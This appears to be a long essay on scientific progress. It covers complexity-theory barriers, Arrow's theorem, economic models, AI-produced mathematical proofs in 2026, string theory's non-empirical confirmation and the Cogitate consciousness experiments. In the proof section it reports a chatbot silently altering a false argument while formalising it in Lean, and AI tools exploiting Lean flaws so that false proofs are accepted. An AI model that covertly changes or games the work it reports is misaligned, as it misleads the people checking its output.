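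In Wagner and Berger's terms, algebrisation elaborates relativisation, since it excludes a larger class of methods for a similar reason. Natural proofs address a different class. None of the three results shows that the problem is unsolvable. Ryan Williams's 2010 circuit result avoids all three barriers, though it covers only a restricted kind of circuit. The barriers are also useful day to day, because a referee can ask whether a claimed proof would still work with an oracle. If it would, the referee knows the proof is wrong without having to find the mistake.

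A result can settle a lot without settling a field's main question. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The hypothesis is, roughly, that a standard problem in NP takes exponential time to solve. Even if the disproof holds, P could still differ from NP, because the problem could take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time. The function 2^√n, for example, grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ but eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

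### Arrow's theorem and what followed

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings of candidates into one ranking for the whole group. In its modern form it says that with three or more candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its ranking is complete and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
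- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- There is no dictator whose strict preferences always prevail.

Julian Blau published a counterexample to Arrow's original statement of his theorem in 1957, and Arrow repaired the theorem in the 1963 edition of his book. This first improvement elaborated the theorem by making it more rigorous.

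Other theorists examined what happens when one condition is relaxed. Amartya Sen required only strict preference to be transitive, so A could tie with B, and B with C, even if A ranked above C. This allows a rule without a dictator, which ranks A above B if everyone prefers A and otherwise treats them as tied. But Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member has a veto. Robert Wilson dropped the unanimity condition in 1972 and showed that, unless a rule fixes some rankings in advance, it either has a dictator, always reverses one person's preferences, or declares everything tied. Both results are elaborations, because they reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions.

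Relaxing the first condition helps much more. Duncan Black had already shown in 1948 that majority voting works when candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. In 1966 Sen replaced this with a weaker condition on how voters rank any three candidates. He also showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if one can measure how strongly each person prefers one candidate to another. It can be avoided if these strengths can also be compared between people, since one can then, for instance, add them up.

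Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 applied the ideas to another problem, whether voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. They proved that if a rule selects one winner and at least three candidates can win, the rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. This is proliferation, and Gibbard's proof uses Arrow's theorem as a step. In 2007 Franz Dietrich and Christian List derived Arrow's theorem from a more general one about groups that vote on logically connected propositions, which is close to integration.

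This list has to omit competition and variation because those relations involve conflicting predictions, and two correct theorems cannot conflict. Economists and philosophers still dispute which of Arrow's conditions to give up, but they now know what giving up each one would make possible.

### From the model to its target

Arrow's theorem shows that some combinations of voters' rankings cause trouble, but not how often real electorates have them. Gerry Mackie re-examined well-known historical cases in which majorities supposedly preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that almost none of them hold up. The theory of P and NP has a similar gap, because it usually concerns the worst cases as inputs grow without limit. Engineers regularly solve instances of the hardest problems in NP with hundreds of thousands of variables, because instances that arise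 in practice are often easier than the worst ones.

Theorems add to what is known about a model, but researchers have to argue separately that the model resembles what they want to understand. This is also true of theorems in AI alignment. Economists have thought about this kind of argument for longer than most, because they use many models that nobody takes literally.

In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin occupy a chequerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board usually sorts itself into clusters much more uniform than this rule requires. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden argued that the board is an imaginary city rather than a simplified real one. He argued that readers infer from imaginary cities to real ones much as they might infer from cities they have studied to one they haven't. The inference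 is stronger when the model world is credible, like a realistic novel whose events could have happened.

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler gave a related account in *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014). They hold that people reason from cases as well as from general rules, and that a model adds a theoretical case to the stock of real ones. The economist supplies the case, and whoever faces a practical problem judges how similar the case is to it. This explains why economists keep models they know to be false, and why they can use two models that contradict each other. It also makes a model hard to refute, because if it fails in one market, its defender can say that the market wasn't similar enough.

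Franklin Fisher complained in 1989 that the theory of oligopoly, or markets with few sellers, had become a collection of examples of what can happen, with few results about what must happen. Models of price wars illustrate his complaint. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model in which price wars start when demand is unexpectedly low, because firms cannot tell a slump from a rival's cheating. Two years later, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner published one in which firms compete hardest during booms, when cheating is most profitable. Both derivations are valid, so neither counts against the other. Dani Rodrik, in *Economics Rules* (2015), defends this growing collection of models and says that economists also get better at choosing among them. As with the two theories of bargaining, having more models helps only if economists can tell beforehand which one fits, for instance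 by checking how well firms can see each other's prices.

### The machine-written proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, proofs suddenly began to appear faster than people could read them. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published family. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

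About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that share on November 29. DeMillo and Lipton write that 162 papers were machine-verified, which is 44% of the 372 families but 22% of the 722 manuscripts. The two figures roughly agree if the 162 are results rather than papers.

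OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors on October 7, a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Reusing results also spreads mistakes. The release included a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and that proof relied on two other new manuscripts that nobody had yet confirmed.

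*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed about any formal proof. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does Lean accept the code without errors? Is the result that the code proves really that theorem, and not some other? And does the proof pass only because of a flaw in the kernel?

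Only someone who understands the mathematics can answer the first question, and Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match for the released results. Even when they do match, the written proof may not be the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

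They found the same type of mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They do not claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. Mathematicians may therefore have a correct theorem with an explanation that nobody has verified.

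Buzzard's last question worries DeMillo and Lipton most. They report that in the summer of 2026, AI tools found flaws in Lean that let it accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker also missed the errors. Their paper is dated November 18. Two days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with its model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the primes are spread. The proof is a much larger test, with 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper.

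The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These precautions strongly address the worry about bugs, at least for this proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December 2 whether to award its $1 million prize.

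### Whether more proofs mean more knowledge

A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is useful even if nobody can read it. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without reading the proof's 17 million lines. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an unreadable proof conveys a single bit, verified or not verified, and that its usefulness is effectively zero, which is too strong in this case.

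The certified theorem also supersedes one of the most admired results of the October release, a 199-page proof that the function in question has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the hypothesis, all the disputed zeros have real part exactly 1/2, so the October theorem became a corollary within seven weeks. The method of its proof may remain useful for longer. Leech and colleagues report that it contains a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, and that other work already builds on it.

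On Bird's account, progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so the certified proof is an enormous step, at least for those who accept that knowledge can rest on a machine's check. Dellsén instead equates progress with increased understanding, and most of that is still to come. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it.

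Few of the October results will serve as assumptions for a large existing literature, so their value depends more on whether people can learn from them. Mathematicians quoted by Infobae had very different first impressions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, which would help outsiders see what it can and cannot do.

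Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians reward one another for solving problems only as a measurable proxy for new understanding. Counting solutions worked tolerably well because a human usually had to understand something new to solve an old problem. It works less well when a machine can produce a solution that the person using it has not read.

The count of solved problems is also becoming unreliable. Press reports credited Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems, with 2,616 solutions by December 1. *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026), published on DeMillo's own blog, Number 10, replies that many of the mechanically accepted submissions had already been classified as answering the wrong question. The blog is hardly neutral, but Buzzard's first question is meant to catch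 this kind of failure.

In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reported that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that the company was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The claim cannot be counted as progress yet, because other mathematicians can neither check the proof nor safely build on it until it is released.

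## Arguments for theories that cannot yet be tested

A proof about a physical theory does not settle whether the theory describes the world. String theorists have worked for decades without knowing whether theirs does. String theory, in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings instead of point particles, is the most popular candidate for a single theory of all the forces, including gravity. According to Wolchover (2026) in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, the strings are on the scale of billionths of trillionths of trillionths of a centimetre, probably too small ever to detect. Probing such lengths directly would require a collider with roughly a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful one built so far.

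The theory also requires six extra dimensions of space, curled up very small. There are at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to curl them up, and each gives a universe with different properties, so a measurement that contradicts one version leaves a vast number of others. This limits the claim in the title of King's College London's *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (2026). Physicists there surveyed millions of string models and found that only a subset would fit the heavier of two possible axions, which are hypothetical particles of dark matter. Detecting that axion would rule out some models but not string theory itself, and nobody has detected an axion yet.

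Wolchover's impression is that the typical theorist in a prestigious physics department still gives string theory a good chance of being at least partly correct. The philosopher Richard Dawid has spent much of his career asking whether such confidence can be reasonable.

### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid presented three arguments in his book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) and restated them in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017).

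The no-alternatives argument applies when physicists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. Dawid argues that this failure suggests few alternatives exist, which makes the existing theory more likely to be right.

The argument from unexpected explanation is that the theory explains things it was not built to explain. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking used thermodynamics to derive a formula for the entropy of a black hole, a measure of how many internal arrangements the black hole could have. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the arrangements in a string-theory model of a black hole and got the same formula. This resembles a successful novel prediction, but the agreement is between two calculations, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

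The third argument, which Dawid calls meta-inductive, is that earlier theories in the same tradition went on to pass their tests. From the 1980s, particle physicists strongly believed in the Higgs mechanism, which gives elementary particles mass, because they knew of no other account that fitted the data. Experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. The physicists had trusted the general mechanism but had little faith in any specific model of it.

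Dawid concedes that each of these arguments is weak on its own. Physicists may have found no alternative because they weren't clever enough. An unexpected explanation may come from some deeper principle that other theories share. Past successes are weak evidence if the new theory isn't like the old ones.

He thinks the arguments support one another because they all concern how many alternatives exist. If physicists routinely overlooked good alternatives, the theories they trusted would usually have failed when tested, so a record of success is evidence that physicists don't routinely overlook them. Unexpected explanations would also suggest that there are few alternatives, because if only a few theories are possible and there are many problems to solve, each theory will probably have to solve several.

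### Why a failed search can raise a theory's probability

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put the first argument into Bayesian form, in which evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability. They used four variables:

- Y is the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and make distinguishable predictions about some set of future experiments.
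- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is the observation that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the scientists' skill and resources.

A theory counts as an alternative in this sense only if it solves the problem in a different way and makes different predictions, so changing the value of a constant is not enough.

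The proof needs five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failed search carries no further information about T.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that both have some probability, the larger number makes T less likely and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure less likely.

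The reasoning is easiest to follow with only two possibilities, "few alternatives" and "many". Let their probabilities be y₁ and y₂, let t₁ and t₂ be the probabilities of T in the two cases, and let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that the search fails. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)·P(F) = y₁y₂(t₁ − t₂)(f₁ − f₂)

Both brackets are positive, since T and a failed search are each more likely when alternatives are few. T and F therefore occur together more often than they would by chance, so learning F raises the probability of T. The full proof adds up terms like this for every pair of numbers and every level of difficulty. It also works for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives but isn't certain of it.

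Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few or many alternatives, and its probability of being adequate is 0.5 if there are few and 0.1 if there are many. Before any search for alternatives, the theory's probability of being adequate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. A thorough search then finds none, a result with a probability of 0.8 if there are few alternatives and 0.4 if there are many. The probability that there are few rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67, and the theory's probability of being adequate rises to 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.37.

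| Search that found nothing | Chance of failure if few alternatives | Chance of failure if many | Theory's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeble | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Certain to succeed if there are many | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |

The feeble search hardly changes the theory's probability, because it would probably have failed however many alternatives there were. Even the perfect search in the last row can't raise that probability above 0.5, which is its value when alternatives are few.

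Dawid and colleagues point out that the argument is weaker because nobody knows in advance how thorough a search was. Suppose it is equally likely that the problem was manageable, as in the thorough search, or so hard that any search would have been feeble. After the failure, the theory's probability rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, while the probability that the problem is very hard rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

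To remedy this, they suggest using the field's record to estimate the number of alternatives. If similar theories have usually passed their tests, that suggests alternatives tend to be few in this field. Suppose the record raises the probability of few alternatives from 0.5 to 0.8. The theory's probability then starts at 0.42 instead of 0.30, and a thorough search that finds no alternatives raises it to 0.46. With these numbers, the record raises the theory's probability more than the search does.

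### Who decides what counts as an alternative

The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a theory of gravity that is not meant to unify it with the other forces. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he objects that string theory does have alternatives, and that one can rule out the alternatives to any theory, right or wrong, by choosing suitable assumptions. If physicists insist that a theory of quantum gravity must also unify all the forces, they exclude Rovelli's approach before comparing any results, even though the forces may not be unified in nature.

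Oriti (2017), who also works on quantum gravity, takes this further in *No alternative to proliferation*. He argues that physicists can say there is no alternative only after they have judged the existing rivals too speculative or too undeveloped. Their reasons for those judgements are the real evidence, and the no-alternatives argument only restates the result. If they also count the absence of rivals in the theory's favour, they use the same reasons twice.

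The formal version does not remove this problem, because Dawid and colleagues leave it to the scientific community to decide what counts as a distinct theory, and Oriti questions that community's judgement. Comparing how developed the theories are is not straightforward either. A theory that has had most of the researchers and money for forty years should be ahead of its rivals, so Oriti suggests that one might have to correct its rate of progress for the resources it has used.

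Oriti also worries that the argument changes how physicists behave. If it persuades them, fewer will work on rival theories, the search for alternatives will be less thorough, and a failure to find one will be weaker evidence for the theory. In the example above, someone who kept using the figures for a thorough search would put the theory's probability at 0.37 when it should be 0.31. Oriti therefore recommends responding to a shortage of tests by developing as many alternatives as possible. A well-developed rival can expose a hidden assumption in the favoured theory or suggest an experiment that its supporters would not have thought of.

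Theorists can write down the constraints and try to prove that only one theory satisfies them. Physicists call this bootstrapping, and Wolchover describes recent attempts. In August 2025 Clifford Cheung and three collaborators assumed, among other things, that the basic objects in nature are "ultrasoft", which roughly means that they avoid concentrating energy at ever smaller points. Only string theory's formulas for how two strings scatter off each other satisfied their assumptions. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit called this "sophistry", because physicists already knew that strings are ultrasoft.

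In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two collaborators derived one of the same formulas without assuming ultrasoftness. They started from a theory of ordinary particles with a very high degree of supersymmetry, a symmetry that relates particles with different spins. The observed world does not have that much symmetry, and the result covers only an approximation to the full formula. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on another approach to quantum gravity, questions an assumption behind all this work, because at the smallest scales spacetime may be so far from flat that it makes no sense to speak of particles scattering. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replies that a complete theory should still describe what happens in flat space.

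These results are better evidence than a failed search for alternatives because they rule out every alternative that meets the assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. Rovelli's objection still applies to the assumptions, but critics can now challenge each one separately.

### Can anyone estimate the number of alternatives?

The philosopher Tushar Menon accepts that a failed search for alternatives may raise a theory's probability but objects that the increase may be negligible. The example above assumed that there were equally likely to be few alternatives or many. If the probability that there are few is only 0.01, the theory's probability starts at 0.104, and a thorough but failed search raises it to 0.108. Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument becomes significant only if one picks the starting probabilities in an implausible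 way.

Dawid replied in the 2021 preprint *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. His reply therefore depends on the field's record, as the remedy for a hard problem did.

Other critics question the proof's assumptions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, identifies the assumption that the difficulty of a problem is independent of the number of alternatives, and proves a more general version of the theorem. The assumption could fail, for instance, because a problem might be hard when very few theories could solve it. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can convince only people who already accept that evidence of this kind can confirm a theory.

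The historical record is hard to interpret. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects to treating general relativity as an earlier example of a theory that physicists trusted before testing it, because Einstein was checking it against Mercury's orbit while he built it and alternatives were in circulation at the time. Oriti adds that a few successes are not enough. One would have to show that physicists trusted the earlier theories mainly for the reasons Dawid gives, and that theories trusted for those reasons rarely failed.

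In a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Nowry (2024) argues that Dawid's arguments would have supported a theory that failed, Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Nowry also counts the absence of evidence for supersymmetry at the LHC as a failure, since many physicists had expected the collider to find it.

Oriti also cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who found that scientists in almost every field have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later turned out to fit their evidence equally well. In 1850 no physicist had a serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravity, yet general relativity would have fitted every observation they had.

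Dawid's definitions partly answer this objection. He claims only that a theory is viable within a specified range of possible experiments, and Newton's theory did remain viable for most of the measurements that physicists of 1850 could make. But this defence gets weaker as the range widens. String theorists care about energies far beyond any experiment, where the record of tested theories does not apply directly.

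### Testability, beauty and surprise

In a 2014 comment in *Nature*, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk rejected the idea that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not be tested experimentally. Dawid thinks part of this dispute is about the word "confirmed". Physicists often use it to mean "established beyond reasonable doubt", while he uses it to mean "made more probable". He says non-empirical arguments have never conclusively confirmed a theory in any science, and he expects experiments to remain the only way to do so.

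A more cautious position is that such arguments show only that a theory is worth working on. This fits Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, examines the choice using J. J. Sakurai's 1960 theory of the strong nuclear force. Dawid answers that the best reason to commit to a theory is that it is likely to be right. He also thinks this probability is worth knowing for its own sake, like the fact that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs. But according to his recent essay *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, string theorists now mostly defend their work in public as worth pursuing. He admits that in the 1990s they were too confident about completing the theory, but thinks the arguments for it look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

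The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that a taste for beautiful theories had led her colleagues astray. Dawid doesn't defend beauty either. Nobody has a clear measure of beauty, or of simplicity, which is one of Kuhn's values, and the belief that beautiful theories tend to be true is a dogma unless observations support it. The no-alternatives argument at least starts from an observation, that people searched for an alternative and found none. Hossenfelder does not reject all such reasoning, and said that one of the bootstrap papers "strengthens the argument for string theory".

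Past success does not necessarily justify an aesthetic criterion for judging theories. Physicists have often preferred "natural" theories, whose constants do not need delicate adjustment to fit the world. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) accepts that this preference has often succeeded, but argues that the successes support only the part of the idea that can be stated without appeal to taste, and that this part was never in dispute.

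Unification, the explanation of seemingly separate phenomena by one theory, may look like another matter of taste. In *Unification and Surprise* (2025), Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue that it counts as evidence when scientists had good reason to doubt that a unified theory could be built at all. In their example, one unified theory and nine others fit the data, and the unified one gets twice the probability of any other, which is 2/11 or 0.18. If physicists could have built a unified theory whatever the world was like, finding one leaves this at 0.18. But suppose there was only a 1 in 10 chance that a unified theory would fit the data if the correct theory were not unified. Finding one then raises the probability to

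(2/11) / (2/11 + 0.1 × 9/11) = 0.69

or 0.66 after allowing for a possible second unified theory.

The same reasoning explains why connecting many events doesn't make a conspiracy theory more credible. The people who invent such theories have so much freedom that it would be surprising if they failed to find connections. But surprise is evidence only if it comes from a sound understanding of which theories are possible, rather than from ignorance. To use the argument, physicists again have to estimate how many possible theories nobody has written down.

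### What a field needs before these arguments carry weight

A no-alternatives argument requires that people have tried to build rival theories, with enough time and money that they would probably have succeeded if there were many to find. Their failures must also be on record, since an unrecorded attempt looks the same as no attempt. Even before this, a theory's supporters need to establish what it would achieve and how that compares with other programmes. Superdeterminism, for example, is the proposal that physicists' choices of what to measure are correlated with the hidden properties of the particles they measure. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers whether its supporters could use a no-alternatives argument, and finds that they have yet to establish either point.

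The field must also have earlier theories that have been tested, and their failures have to count as well as their successes. Dawid says that non-empirical confirmation becomes significant only if there is empirical confirmation somewhere else in the research field. String theorists can point to the Standard Model of particle physics, though critics doubt that string theory resembles it closely enough. Dawid and colleagues note that philosophical theories, by contrast, have no record of empirical testing, so nobody can use data to work out how strongly a failure to find alternatives supports them.

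Finally, the searchers have to be independent of one another. If two groups independently conduct thorough searches and both fail, the probability of the theory in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.42. If the second group only repeats the first group's reasoning, the probability rises only to 0.37, however many people were involved. Researchers who trained in the same departments, apply to the same funders and accept the same definition of the problem are likely to overlook the same alternatives. Oriti thinks modern science has made this worse, because large projects and professional careers reward caution. In quantum gravity, several groups are working on different approaches. But Wolchover describes the field as split between people who think string theory is worth studying and people who don't, so the physicists who know string theory best are seldom the ones developing its rivals.

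## Experiments designed to compare rival theories

String theorists have no experiment that bears directly on their theory. Neuroscientists who study consciousness, which here means subjective experience such as feeling pain or seeing red, have hundreds of experiments and still disagree about what explains it. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review from 2021, counted 29 theories. Four of them get most of the attention:

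- According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to many other areas.
- Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a system's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect phi to be highest in a network towards the back of the cortex.
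- According to recurrent processing theory, a percept becomes conscious through loops of activity between lower and higher sensory areas.
- Higher-order theories hold that people are conscious of something when their brain also represents the fact that they are perceiving it.

### Many experiments, few comparisons

*The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, by Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021), collects brain studies from 2001 to 2019 whose authors related their results to at least one of these four theories. The database, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022, covers 412 experiments from 365 papers. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. Of all the experiments, 35% were designed to test a theory's predictions, and 7% tested the predictions of more than one. In 41%, the authors brought up a theory only when they discussed their results. Such interpretations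 have the weakness Merton saw in after-the-fact explanations of newspaper reading, since the results were never going to contradict the theory. Experiments designed to test a theory challenged one more often than the rest.

The database records what authors concluded but not which theory they favoured beforehand, so it can't show how often researchers confirmed their own theory. The findings still give some reason for suspicion. Together, the experiments implicated almost the entire brain in consciousness, but when Yaron and colleagues sorted them by the theory they supported, each group's findings were largely in the areas that theory predicted. Timing showed the same pattern. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting GNWT placed the brain's signature of consciousness on average about 340 milliseconds after the stimulus, and those supporting recurrent processing theory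 placed it at about 228 milliseconds.

Yaron and colleagues also trained a program to predict which theory or theories an experiment's authors would say it supported, based only on the experiment's methods. They left out higher-order theories, which had only 12 experiments. The program was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for guesses based only on how common each outcome was.

The best predictor of which theory an experiment supported was whether it compared states, such as waking and dreamless sleep, or contents, such as a face that people notice and one they miss. Among experiments that supported IIT, 79% studied states, while 97% of those that supported recurrent processing theory studied contents. When the team analysed each kind separately, methods predicted which theory an experiment supported no better than chance for states and only slightly better for contents, though there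 may have been too few experiments to detect a bias.

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, therefore doubts that the 80% figure shows pervasive bias. It may show that the theories often address different aspects of consciousness. That explanation is more charitable, but it doesn't make the theories easier to compare. If one group finds what it expects in sleepers and another finds what it expects in people looking at faces, neither result counts against the other group's theory. All four theories make claims about both states and contents, so researchers could test each one in both ways.

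### How rivals agree on a test

"We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told The New York Times (2025). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had championed a way around this problem, the adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design a test together. Melloni and 41 other scientists formed the Cogitate consortium to compare GNWT and IIT in this way. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan for two experiments. The procedure was roughly as follows:

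1. Proponents of both theories and neutral researchers looked for questions on which the theories give different answers.
2. They agreed on an experiment and on the methods of measurement.
3. They registered publicly which results would count for or against each theory, and how much weight each prediction should have.
4. Six laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data, and neutral teams analysed it without the theorists.
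5. For the brain scans, the analysts refined their methods on a third of the data, registered the changes, and then ran the analysis on the other two thirds.
6. The neutral researchers reported the results, and each camp added its own interpretation.

The third step is meant to prevent disputes like the one over whether balancing belonged to realism's core. In Cogitate, the theorists had to say how central a prediction was before they knew whether it would fail.

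### What Cogitate predicted and found

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, published in *Nature*) reports the first experiment, which had 256 participants. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which locates brain activity well but is slow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. Electrodes are both fast and precise, but they record activity only where doctors have placed them.

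Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forward. In some blocks, participants had to spot a particular face and a particular object, so the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, they had to spot a particular letter and a particular symbol instead. This helped the team separate activity related to seeing a picture from activity related to the task.

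The experiment could test whether the activity that each theory requires was present when people saw something. All the pictures were easy to see, so if the activity was absent, the theory's supporters couldn't attribute its absence to a faint stimulus. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't identify what distinguishes seeing something from missing it.

| Question | GNWT's prediction | IIT's prediction |
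|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what people see? | The prefrontal cortex must hold it | The back of the cortex holds the most, and adding prefrontal activity doesn't help |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly, with the prefrontal cortex | The same areas, throughout, with early visual areas at the back |

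On the first question, a program could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal ones. Chance was 50%, so both theories' predictions held. The program could also identify the direction of a face with about 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex (chance was 33%), but not from the prefrontal electrodes or prefrontal MRI data. Prefrontal MEG gave 35% accuracy, and even that signal may have leaked in from areas further back. People could see which way the faces pointed, so this is a problem for a theory in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything we are conscious of. Adding prefrontal activity didn't improve the program's accuracy, as IIT predicted, but GNWT is compatible with that too.

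The second question produced the clearest failure for GNWT. The theory predicts that the workspace updates when a picture gives way to a blank screen, because experience changes. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. This failure is hard to blame on the method, since the analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared. IIT passed, because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the picture lasted. But information about the direction of a face faded after half a second even when the face was still on the screen.

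IIT failed most clearly on the third question. It predicted fast, sustained synchronisation within the back of the cortex, but the observed synchronisation was slow and brief. The evidence for this failure is weaker than the evidence for GNWT's, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. GNWT also failed on the registered measure. An exploratory measure did show links with the prefrontal cortex at about the predicted time, but this is weaker support because nobody had committed to that measure beforehand.

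The procedure was less strict for the electrode data, which provide much of the evidence on timing. Few patients have implants, so the team could not set aside a third of them to refine the analysis and had no separate sample on which to confirm the results.

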